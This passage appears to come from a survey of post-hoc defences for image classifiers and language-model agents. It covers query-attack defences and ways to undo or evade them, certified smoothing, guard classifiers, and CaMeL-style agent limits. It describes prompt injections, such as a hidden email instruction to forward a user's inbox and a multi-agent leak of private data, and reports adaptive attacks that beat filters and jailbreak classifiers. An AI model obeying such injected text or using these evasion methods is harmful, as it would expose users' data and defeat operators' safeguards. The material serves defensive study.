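DLD has the best results, but its lowest accuracies all come from simulated annealing, a weak attack that left even the undefended networks with accuracies of 58.1%, 61.5% and 78.0%. DLD therefore added only three to five percentage points against it. The test doesn't measure how well DLD would work against an efficient attack designed to defeat it.

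The protection gives customers misleading scores. With only two labels, a true margin of 5.94 means a confidence of 99.7%, but DLD turns it into a margin of 0.02 and a confidence of about 50%. Fu and colleagues do not report a calibration error.

### Calculating the true margin

By Kerckhoffs's principle, a defender should assume that the attacker knows how the scores were altered. For DLD, this knowledge appears to be enough to undo the alteration completely. In the lowest interval, the lower branch gives values below 1.8 and the upper branch gives values above it, so the attacker can tell which branch produced a reported margin. A reported margin of 4.026 must come from the upper branch, so the true margin is (4.026 − 1.8)/0.7 = 3.18. A reported margin of 0.882 must come from the lower branch, so the true margin is (1.8 − 0.882)/0.3 = 3.06. The same method works in every interval.

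The attacker needs only the interval length and the number that sets the slopes, and the default values of both are public. The attacker can then calculate the true margin from one query and run the ordinary Square Attack as if there were no defence. None of the four tactics in the experiments uses this method.

Fu and colleagues do discuss a related weakness of the random version. An attacker can repeat a query until it returns two different margins, the larger of which must come from the upper branch. If both branches are equally likely, this takes three queries on average (they give five). They therefore recommend the deterministic version, but it has the same two non-overlapping branches.

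RLS has a similar weakness. The random scale multiplies every difference between logits by the same number, so it cancels out when one difference is divided by another. In the example, the attacker can compute

(log of top score − log of second score) / (log of second score − log of third score)

With logits of 2, 1 and 0, this ratio is 1 at every scale. If a change to the image lowers the top logit to 1.8, the ratio falls to 0.8, also at every scale. It reaches zero when the top two labels tie, which is where the predicted label flips. The attacker can therefore use the ratio instead of the margin, without averaging. With many labels, dividing the margin by the spread of all the log-scores would probably be more stable.

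Dashtbani and colleagues derive the rule behind this, which is that scaling raises the ratio of any two scores to the power m, but they use it to show that the labels stay in the same order. They tested RLS against only one adaptive attack, averaging, and not against an attacker who uses ratios of log-score gaps.

Rounding could hinder such an attacker. At m = 1,000, the second score in the example is around e^−1000, which ordinary software stores as zero. If m ranges from 0.5 to 1,000, only about one query in a hundred has a scale below 10, and the attacker might have to wait for one. But in Dashtbani and colleagues' threat model, the service returns the scaled logits, which don't have this problem.

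*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer defence that would be harder to undo by algebra. It uses the model's own gradients to choose scores that point the attacker in a direction as different as possible from the useful one. The operator needs access to those gradients, and the service has to solve an optimisation problem for each query. The defence also distorts the scores more than RLS and AAA do. On ImageNet, the absolute changes to the scores added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for RLS and 0.28 for AAA. A total of 0.58 is equivalent to moving 29 percentage points of confidence from some labels to others.

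Javeri and colleagues tested the three defences on an ImageNet network against two attacks, averaging and Pendulum. The more successful attack had a success rate of 40.53% against AAA, 36.19% against RLS and 30.12% against the new defence. However, the ordinary Square Attack succeeded 33.83% of the time against the new defence on the same network, so 30.12% is not the new defence's worst case, and its lead over RLS may be small.

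### Attacks that don't use the scores

AAA, RLS, DLD and the gradient-based defence all keep the model's labels, so an altered image that fooled the model before still fools it. These defences therefore don't stop attackers who can find such an image without the scores, either by using only the labels or by transferring an attack from another model. The papers on AAA, RLS and DLD acknowledge that the three defences don't stop label-only attacks, and Chen and colleagues say that AAA doesn't stop transfer attacks either.

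Returning no scores also gives a service only limited protection. It would force attackers to use label-only methods, which Chen and colleagues considered too slow to be a serious threat. In their test with an L2 budget of 1.5, a label-only attack called RamBo left a CIFAR-10 network at 94.10% accuracy after 2,500 queries, while the score-based Square Attack left it at 0.31%. But at a budget of 2.5, RamBo reduced accuracy to 10.38%.

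Label-only attacks have also become more efficient. Liu and colleagues found a better starting direction by analysing how much coarse and fine detail the image contains, which takes no queries. On an ImageNet network, an attacker who starts in that direction reaches a wrong label at an average L-infinity distance of 0.078, compared with 0.363 for ordinary random noise, so the later search has much less perturbation to remove. The researchers also reported successful attacks on commercial services.

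A transferred attack is more likely to succeed when the attacker's substitute model closely resembles the target. Liu and colleagues note that attacks using substitutes do much worse when the two networks have different designs or were trained on different kinds of images. An operator who runs a well-known public model is therefore much more exposed than one who runs an unusual private model.

### Detecting the search itself

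Stateful detection records past queries and looks for new ones that are suspiciously similar to them. It can also work against label-only attackers, since they too send many versions of one image. It doesn't help against an attacker who submits a single transferred image.

The first version, from 2020, compared queries from the same account. Later ones, such as Blacklight, improved the comparison, but in 2023 an attack called OARS defeated several of them by adjusting its queries to avoid detection. Liu and colleagues' label-only attack also got past Blacklight, which detected none of it. Three newer detectors then claimed to reduce the success of OARS to 0%:

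- GWAD compares successive changes between queries, because a search has a characteristic pattern of steps.
- QPA links similar queries in a graph and looks for suspicious groups.
- AdvQDet uses a version of CLIP's image network, tuned so that an image and its slightly altered copies have nearly the same embedding.

Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026) re-tested all three in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. GWAD's developers had limited the L2 size of the perturbation. With an L-infinity limit of 0.05 instead, the ordinary Square Attack fooled the model on 99.8% of images, and GWAD flagged only 0.7% of the queries. With an L-infinity limit of 0.01, the attack still succeeded 63.8% of the time, and nearly all the successful images also met the original L2 limit.

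QPA was also weaker under an L-infinity limit. With the limit set at 0.05, the ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 32.5% of images, although QPA flagged 98% of its queries. Changing 150 squares at a time and restarting four times raised the success rate to 67.5%.

AdvQDet was much harder to beat, since it usually recognised an attack within three queries. Ali and colleagues therefore designed DazzlePatch, which hides the search inside other pictures:

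1. Cut out the centre of the target image and place it in a border taken from an unrelated photograph.
2. Run the Square Attack on the centre, with a new border for every query.
3. Once the label is wrong, continue until the model is confident in the wrong label.
4. Put the original border back and submit the result.

When the centre is 160 by 160 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, about half of the image changes from one query to the next. The final image is still within the perturbation budget, which doesn't apply to the earlier queries. Step 3 makes the label more likely to stay wrong when the border returns. Without it, the attack's success rate against AdvQDet fell from 21.0% to 13.5% in one run. The borders also have to be real pictures. With random noise around the centre, AdvQDet flagged 99.57% of queries and the attack succeeded 5.0% of the time.

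The table shows the cumulative share of 200 ImageNet images on which each attack succeeded. A restart repeats the attack with new random choices on the images where it has not yet succeeded. The last column adds random cropping, which cuts away part of the border before the comparison.

| Restarts | Budget | Square Attack, AdvQDet | DazzlePatch, AdvQDet | DazzlePatch, AdvQDet with cropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
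| 0 | 0.05 | 14.0% | 21.0% | 11.0% |
| 9 | 0.05 | 24.5% | 39.0% | 21.5% |
| 15 | 0.07 | 31.0% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| 21 | 0.09 | 49.0% | 75.5% | 49.0% |

The 75.5% comes from a larger perturbation budget than the 0.05 in AdvQDet's original test. At 0.05, the figure is 39.0%, which is still too high for the protection to be near-perfect. Part of that figure isn't due to evading detection, because the Square Attack reached 24.5% with almost every query flagged. Large random changes sometimes fool the classifier within the first few queries, before any detector has many queries to compare.

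Cropping helped considerably, but an attacker can partly overcome it with more effort. Success in a single run rose from 11.0% to 17.0% when the attack used a smaller centre, more averaging and up to 5,000 queries instead of 700.

Restarts matter because no service can store every query forever. QPA clears its memory every 24 hours, and its developers estimated that an attacker would need 333 days on average. But Ali and colleagues' results imply that, at a budget of 0.05, an attacker who uses DazzlePatch and waits for the memory to clear before each restart would have a 54.5% success rate against QPA after five days.

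Detection can also wrongly flag ordinary customers whose images naturally look alike. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera. On German traffic signs, AdvQDet with a similarity threshold of 0.90 wrongly matched 91% of the images of one speed-limit sign to images of other signs. Raising the threshold to 0.95 reduced this to 32%, but the rate for another speed-limit sign was still 73%. These mistakes can be worse than a rejected request. AdvQDet answers a flagged query with the stored label of the most similar earlier image, so a customer who sends a picture of one speed limit could get back the label of another.

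## Can a defence added afterwards come with a guarantee?

A post-hoc defence can come with a mathematical guarantee, but only against very small changes. The usual method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an input, has the model classify each copy, and returns the most common label. If the vote is clear enough, a proof shows that no perturbation below a certain size can change that label. The guarantee holds even against a fully informed attacker, so it cannot be overturned by a better attack, unlike the robustness results for uncertified diffusion purifiers such as DiffPure.

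A model's certified accuracy is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly with such a guarantee. Unlike measured robust accuracy, it is a lower limit on worst-case accuracy.

### From a vote to a guaranteed radius

Earlier papers had proved weaker guarantees for the same procedure. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the strongest one possible from the vote alone. No change with an L2 size below R can alter the majority label, where

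R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the majority label. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. For p = 0.9 that point is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius R is about 0.64.

The reasoning takes four steps:

1. The noisy copies of an image form a cloud around it. An attacker who changes the image moves the whole cloud by the same amount but cannot change its shape.
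2. If the move is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote can change only gradually.
3. The defender knows only that at least a share p of the original cloud gets the label "cat". In the worst case, the boundary of the "cat" region is flat, at right angles to the attacker's move, and at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image.
4. A move of length d towards that boundary reduces the "cat" share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve below z. This is more than half as long as d is less than R.

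In the example, a change of size 0.5 can reduce the "cat" share from 90% to 61% at worst, so "cat" still wins. At 0.64, the worst case is a tie.

For a linear model, the formula gives the exact distance to the nearest wrong answer. The earlier model, with 784 pixels, weights of ±0.1 and a score of 2, has its boundary at an L2 distance of 2/2.8, or 0.71. With σ = 0.5, about 92.3% of noisy copies keep the label, from which the formula also gives 0.71. The attack with a budget of 8/255 had an L2 size of 0.88, so it could succeed. In a deep network, the true distance may be larger than R.

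A radius of 0.64 is tiny for a photograph. A standard ImageNet input has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so a change of 0.64 spread evenly over them alters each by about 0.42 on the 0 to 255 scale.

### Sampling and abstention

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the system estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to pick the likeliest label and then 100,000 new ones to count how often the model gave that label. From the count they calculated a lower limit for p that is too high at most 0.1% of the time. If 9,100 out of 10,000 copies get the label "cat", for example, the lower limit is about 90%. If the limit is 50% or less, the system abstains.

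The number of copies also limits the radius, because even a unanimous vote does not prove that p is 1. With σ = 0.5 and the same 0.1% risk, a unanimous vote certifies a radius of 0.75 with 100 copies, 1.23 with 1,000, 1.60 with 10,000 and 1.91 with 100,000.

An operator usually sees only the image that arrives, which an attacker may already have altered. The certificate is still useful because it covers every image within R of the one received. If the attacker's change was smaller than R, the original image would have got the same label.

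### Why an ordinary model needs a denoiser

The proof works for any classifier, but an ordinary one's votes are often wrong because it wasn't trained on such noisy images. On an ImageNet input, noise with σ = 0.5 has an L2 size of about 194, roughly 300 times the certified radius in the example.

Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their network on noisy images, so theirs was not a post-hoc defence. It reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. When Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, applied smoothing to an ordinary ImageNet network, its certified accuracy at that radius was 4%.

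Their remedy was to put a denoiser in front of the unchanged classifier. The proof still applies because the two together count as one model. The denoiser's task is easier than a purifier's because it only has to remove random noise of a known strength, not find the attacker's change.

Salman and colleagues left the classifier unchanged but trained their own denoisers to put in front of it. A denoiser that also learned to preserve the classifier's label worked better than one that learned only to restore the picture, even though its pictures had strange artefacts. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose to 33%, or 31% when they treated the classifier as a black box and trained the denoiser on substitute models. They also put denoisers in front of image services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, using 100 noisy copies of each image.

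Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, removed the need for a custom denoiser by combining a public diffusion model with a public classifier, without training either. The diffusion model removes the noise in a single step instead of the usual many. This gives a blurry but mostly faithful picture, whereas many small steps tend to add sharp details that can belong to the wrong object.

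The combination certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points more than any earlier method, including those that trained the classifier for the purpose. Clean accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 88.6% for the classifier alone. The combination works well partly because diffusion models are trained on many noise levels. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, a classifier got 72.3% of images right after a standard diffusion model had cleaned them, but only 60.1% after cleaning by a denoiser trained on that one noise level.

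### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet at three L2 radii. For methods with a fixed noise level, it gives the best result among the levels tested.

| Method | Base classifier | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Trained on noise | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Salman and colleagues, 2020 | Unchanged | 33% | 14% | – |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | Unchanged | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% |
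| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | Fine-tuned | 74% | 64% | 40% |
| Dual smoothing, 2025 | Unchanged | 54.6% | 40.4% | 15.6% |
| Dual smoothing, 2025 | Fine-tuned | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |

The highest figures come from Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They searched for noise that the diffusion model removes badly and fine-tuned the classifier on the results, so their defence is not post-hoc. They tested only 100 ImageNet images, so the 74% is uncertain by about nine points either way. The same comparison gave 62% with an unchanged classifier.

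*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses the noise level separately for each input, because a little noise is best for certifying small radii but large radii need more. A second smoothed network picks the level, and the final radius is the smaller of the radius within which that choice stays the same and the radius within which the label does. The proofs are computer-checked, but the practical gain on ImageNet is doubtful. Sun and colleagues report improvements over an earlier adaptive method. In their tests, however, the unchanged method of Carlini and colleagues, with the noise level σ fixed at 0.5, certified 64.4% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 52.4% at 1.0, more than even the fine-tuned version of dual smoothing.

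For an unchanged classifier, the 2022 result is still the best in the table. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which also uses pretrained models, did not beat it at the lowest of three noise levels. Other papers have extended the approach to new tasks. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) obtained provable robustness for CLIP without training images, and *Double Down on Defense* (2026) applied smoothing to perceptual hashes, the fingerprints that platforms use to recognise copies of known pictures.

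The much higher figures in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) should not count as certified. The paper reports 81.1% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 for a network without noise training. Its method runs the network once and estimates the response to noise with a linear approximation, instead of running noisy copies through the network. That approximation assumes a small change, but noise with σ = 0.5 has an L2 size of about 28 on a CIFAR-10 image.

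In the paper's own comparison, certified accuracy was 0.8% when the system actually ran the noisy copies through a network without noise training. The proof by Cohen and colleagues requires a lower bound on the network's actual votes, not on an approximation of them. Carlini and colleagues also note that ordinary classifiers often have almost no accuracy under attacks of size 0.5, which is hard to reconcile with a guarantee of 81.1%.

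### The price in model calls

Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image on ImageNet and 100,000 on CIFAR-10, and every copy goes through both the denoiser and the classifier. They report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image on an A100 with batches of 32. Certifying an image with 10,000 copies on one A100 would take more than four hours if that figure is the time per copy, or about eight minutes if it is the time per batch.

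If retraining takes as much compute as a billion undefended queries, the earlier break-even formula shows that a defence that multiplies the compute per query by 10,000 uses more than retraining after about 100,000 queries, which a busy service would receive in hours.

An operator can avoid most of this computation by certifying a test set in advance and voting over fewer copies for live traffic. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image but 0.15 seconds to classify one with 100 copies. The vote over 100 copies abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% for 10,000 copies. It also gives the customer a label without a radius.

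*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces most of the certificate with a faster check, such as whether the model's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. The paper sets the threshold using unlabelled images like those the service will receive. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing with 2,000 copies per image certified 70.06% of images. With 51 copies, 50 of them used to choose the label, 56.11% passed the faster check. Using the full certificate on images that failed the check raised the total to 72.35%, with an average of 829 copies per image.

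This guarantee holds only on average. Over many inputs, at most 5% will be both approved and given a changed label. An attacker who can choose which image to alter could look for images where the check fails. The method also works best for small radii. In its simplest version, keeping errors under attack to 5% requires an error rate on the calibration images of at most 2.7% for a radius of 0.14, but at most 0.4% for a radius of 0.5 (both with σ = 0.5).

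Some purpose-built networks can certify an input with certainty in a single run. They limit how fast the output can change as the input changes, a limit called the Lipschitz constant. If a score is 2 and can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, no input change smaller than 2 can bring it to zero. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled such networks to between one and two billion parameters. But these networks need special layers and have to be trained with them from the start. For ordinary networks the calculated limit is usually far too loose, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes that standard attention layers, which many modern models use, have no such limit.

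### What the guarantee leaves out

A certificate doesn't cover changes larger than its radius. Cohen and colleagues proved that every larger change would fool at least one classifier with the same vote.

The L2 norm also fits other threat models badly. An attack that changes every value of an ImageNet input by 4/255 has an L2 size of 6.1, about ten times the radius in the example. Covering a change of even 1/255 per value would require a radius of 1.52, and Carlini and colleagues certified only 38.1% of images at 1.5. Other kinds of noise can give guarantees for some other norms, but the operator needs a denoiser suited to that noise.

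Stickers, patches, rotation and cropping are usually far outside the guarantee. A 50-by-50-pixel patch that changes each colour value by half its range has an L2 size of about 43.

The certificate shows only that the label is stable, and a stable label can still be wrong. If most noisy copies of a photo of a harmless mole are labelled "malignant", the system certifies that mistake. An attacker can also try to make the system abstain by making the vote nearly even, which may be enough to disrupt a service that has to answer every query.

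### Certifying text

Gaussian noise is ill-defined for words because a language model reads items from a fixed vocabulary (*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, 2026). Smoothing for text therefore uses random edits. *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes random parts of the text, at a higher rate for longer inputs, and measures the certified radius in edits. It uses 1,000 copies to choose the label and 4,000 to estimate the radius.

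A simple version of the argument shows how deletion can give a guarantee. Suppose the system deletes each word with probability q, and the attacker has replaced or inserted r words. With probability qʳ, the system deletes all of the attacker's words, and the copy is one that the original text could also have produced. The attacker can therefore lower the majority label's share by at most 1 − qʳ, and the label is safe if

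p − (1 − qʳ) > 1/2

With q = 0.9 and p = 0.95, this holds for up to five changed words. The classifier must be right 95% of the time with 90% of the words missing, which may be realistic for a long film review but not for a short instruction.

Longer attacks require deleting even more text. To cover 20 inserted words at the same p, the system would have to delete about 97% of the text, leaving six words out of 200. Jailbreaks are often longer than 20 words, and an attacker who writes an entire web page is not limited to a few edits. Agent designs that limit permissions do not depend on how many words the attacker inserts or changes.

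A certificate also depends on a majority vote, and a chatbot rarely gives exactly the same answer twice, so there may be no majority answer to certify. The operator can instead certify a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a filter classes a prompt as harmful. The guarantee then covers the filter's decision but not what the chatbot writes.

Finally, these certificates assume that a few edits leave the right answer unchanged. If adding "not" to a review reverses its meaning, a classifier with a certified radius of one edit would still give both versions the same label, so it would be wrong about at least one of them.

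## How are language models and agents protected without retraining?

Certificates for text cover only a few changed words, so operators of chatbots and agents rely mainly on protections that carry no formal guarantee. They can tell the model which text to trust, filter its inputs and outputs, run several versions of a prompt and compare the results, or limit what an agent can do with text from untrusted sources.

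Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay an electricity bill that arrived by email, and an attacker has hidden an instruction in the email to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the assistant refuses to act, the attack fails, but the bill stays unpaid. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a jailbreak, where a refusal is the right answer. In the email example, the assistant has to ignore the hidden instruction and still use the rest of the email.

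### Marking the text to trust

Spotlighting puts markers around the email, or encodes it, so the model can recognise it as outside material. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the email, so the request is the last thing the model reads. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes both as lighter alternatives to filtering.

Both methods work without training and add little text. Anyone who can write a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) can use them, even through an API. A related method, RPO, uses known attacks and a model's gradients to search automatically for protective wording.

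However, the markers are only advice, and the model can still follow instructions in the email. Repeating the request also does little against injected text made to look like a necessary step in completing that request.

### Filters and guard classifiers

A filter reads the email before the assistant does and scores how much it looks like an attack. If the score is above a threshold, the filter blocks the email. Examples are PromptGuard, PIGuard, a detector from Protect AI, and Google's Model Armor. The first three are small language models that their developers fine-tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks.

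These filters usually discard everything they flag. If one recognises the attack in the email, the assistant loses the bill as well.

Anthropic uses filters in its browser agent, Claude in Chrome, to scan all untrusted content that enters the model's context. It also trains the model to resist prompt injections. Its help page, *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, still warns that the product "carries inherent risks".

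### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic also uses filters against jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company builds them:

1. Write a "constitution" that sets out which kinds of content are harmful and which are acceptable.
2. Use it to generate a large collection of artificial examples.
3. Train one classifier on prompts and another on answers, adding many harmless texts to reduce false alarms.
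4. Run both alongside the chatbot, checking each answer as the model writes it.

When a new threat appears, the company can revise the constitution and retrain the classifiers without changing the chatbot. The first version added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced an older pair of classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange, because some answers look harmless without the question. The new classifier is harder to fool but uses about 50% more compute, so they put a check that uses much less compute in front of it.

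A linear probe is a check that needs little computation. While writing an answer, the chatbot computes thousands of internal numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds the results to get a score, and averages the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one unusual token doesn't set off an alarm. On a 27-billion-parameter open model, this would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion.

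If the probe's score is high, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 also checks the exchange, and the system combines both scores. The table compares the designs. A "serious jailbreak" here is one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Serious jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
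|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is the clearest improvement. The newest design adds less than 1% to the computation needed to run the chatbot, assuming the older pair still added 23%. The drop in refusals is smaller than the paper's headline comparison with 0.38% suggests, because the older design refused only 0.073% in the new tests. The newest design also refuses slightly more than the two designs before it.

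The evidence on jailbreaks is encouraging but limited. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest design, and no single jailbreak got detailed answers to all eight questions. But even if the newest design were no better than the oldest, there would be about a 12% chance of seeing at most one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. Experts outside the reward programme found jailbreaks that worked on every question against the third design in the table, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

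Anthropic uses the newest design to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI has a similar arrangement, in which a fast classifier flags conversations on high-risk topics such as biology for a more compute-intensive check. A firm that uses a model through an API can't add a probe, because the probe needs access to the model's internal activations.

### Running a prompt several times

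SmoothLLM applies the idea of randomised smoothing to jailbreaks. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, designed it against prompts that end in a string of odd characters found by automated search. Such strings often stop working if a few characters change. SmoothLLM therefore does the following:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change a share q of the characters in each.
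2. Send every copy to the model.
3. Judge whether each answer is harmful.
4. Return one of the harmful answers if more than half are harmful, and otherwise one of the harmless ones.

The method works through an API and doesn't require training the chatbot. In one test on Vicuna, an open model, character strings from the GCG search succeeded 98% of the time without a defence. With q at 10% and only two copies, their success rate fell to 13.9%.

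The vote makes the more common outcome even more likely. If the random changes defeat an attack in 80% of copies, a vote over ten copies defeats it 99.4% of the time. But if a persuasive story in plain language still works in 80% of copies, the vote raises its success rate to about 97%. In experiments on Vicuna and GPT-4, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate of PAIR, an attack that rewrites requests in ordinary language.

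Changing characters also makes the model less accurate on harmless prompts. With 5% of the characters changed in each of 20 copies, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. A successor, *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), uses changes that preserve the prompt's meaning, because character changes reduce usefulness too much for the protection they give.

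Robey and colleagues compare the 20 or fewer model calls SmoothLLM needs per prompt with about 256,000 for a GCG attack. This comparison understates the burden of the defence, because an attacker can compute a string once and may reuse it many times, while the service must make the extra calls for every customer's prompt. They also tested an adaptive attack computed on a simplified substitute for SmoothLLM. It was no stronger than the ordinary attack, but a failed transfer from a substitute is weak evidence of robustness.

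MELON uses a similar comparison for agents. It runs the agent normally and records its actions, then runs the agent again with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, such as summarising the material the agent has read. If the agent tries to forward the inbox in both runs, the instruction probably came from the email. MELON needs no training, but an attacker who knows about the second run can try to make the injection work only in the first.

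### Limiting what an agent can do

CaMeL, a design from 2025, assumes that some injections will fool the model and tries to make that harmless. It builds on an idea from Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "lethal trifecta", which is to use two language models with different powers. For the electricity bill, it works like this:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request, but not the email, and writes a short program: find the bill, extract the amount and the account number, pay.
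2. The quarantined model reads the email and extracts the two values. It can't send emails or make payments.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels every value with its origin.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against the operator's security rules.

The hidden instruction, however persuasive, can't make the assistant forward the inbox, because the program contains no forwarding step and the model that wrote it never received the email.

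The attacker can still change the account number in the email. The program would then run as planned and pay the wrong person, so the fourth step is essential. A rule could allow payments only to accounts the user has saved, or require the user's approval for a new one. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes these rules as small Python functions that run whenever the agent calls a tool. Neither model needs training, but somebody has to write suitable rules.

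*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all injections in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, with comparable task performance. It works less well when the agent can't plan ahead. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted it to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for every likely situation. The average plan had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches in AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading unrestricted agents.

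Attackers could also influence which of the planner's prewritten branches these agents followed. For example, a fake cookie notice could lead the agent to click on an advertisement. Security rules do little to prevent this, because a click can have almost any effect.

The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which every agent used CaMeL. One agent fetched data that contained an injection, and a coordinating agent included that data in its instructions to a third agent. The third agent's privileged model treated the whole message as a trusted request and sent private data to the attacker. Sending instructions and data through separate channels fixed this. Across their tests, injections succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with separate channels, though separating the channels made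 the agents somewhat less useful.

CaMeL's published results come from benchmarks, but simpler limits on agents are already in products. Willison (2025) describes two in Claude's browser extension. Users decide which websites it may access, and it asks them before publishing content, making purchases or sharing personal data.

### What the protections cost

He et al. compared several of these defences on AgentDojo with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They used five kinds of pre-written injection, so the first column shows how well the defences work against attackers who don't adapt. The time is how much longer each task takes with the defence when there is no attack. DataSentinel, a trained detector, checks whether a piece of text distracts a model from repeating a secret word. PIPETTE, the paper's own method, retrains the agent.

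| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 61.9% | 44.5% | – |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 57.7% | 43.3% | 0.3 to 1.5 s |
| Sandwiching | 17.1% | 60.8% | 49.1% | 0.4 to 1.4 s |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 63.9% | 25.5% | 0.7 to 1.1 s |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 63.9% | 33.8% | 1.0 to 1.5 s |
| DataSentinel | 23.4% | 57.7% | 36.1% | 12 to 39 s |
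| MELON | 3.9% | 54.6% | 37.7% | 4.5 to 13.5 s |
| CaMeL | 1.7% | 57.7% | 37.1% | not measured |
| PIPETTE (retrained) | 0.5% | 65.0% | 57.9% | −0.5 to 0.6 s |

There were only 97 tasks without an attack, so a gap of two percentage points is about two tasks. The losses under attack are clearer. PromptGuard reduced successful attacks by more than two thirds, but the agent completed far fewer of its users' tasks than with no defence, because the filter discarded data the agent needed. An attacker who only wants to disrupt a service could exploit this.

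The table gives no time for CaMeL because its extra delay varies with the task. Its planner can start again after an error and call the quarantined model any number of times.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve defences. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, presented the work at USENIX Security in 2026. Their attackers repeatedly proposed an attack, tried it on the defended system, scored the result, and used the best attempts to write the next ones.

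They used four versions of this loop. One followed gradients, another trained an attacking model by rewarding its successes, and a third had a language model rewrite promising attacks for up to 800 queries. The fourth was a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes. They chose the methods most likely to work against each defence. The table shows the highest success rates of the automated attacks. For spotlighting, sandwiching and the filters, the agent's model was Gemini 2.5 Pro.

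| Kind of defence | Defences | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Markers and protective prompts | Spotlighting, sandwiching, RPO | 95% to 99% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% to 94% |
| Filters | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks with a secret | MELON | 95% |
| Checks with a secret | DataSentinel | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

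The gap between old and new tests was just as large without any defence. AgentDojo's standard injection never worked on an undefended GPT-5 Mini, but the automated search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A developer who added an ineffective filter to GPT-5 Mini and ran only the standard test could have reported that no attacks succeeded.

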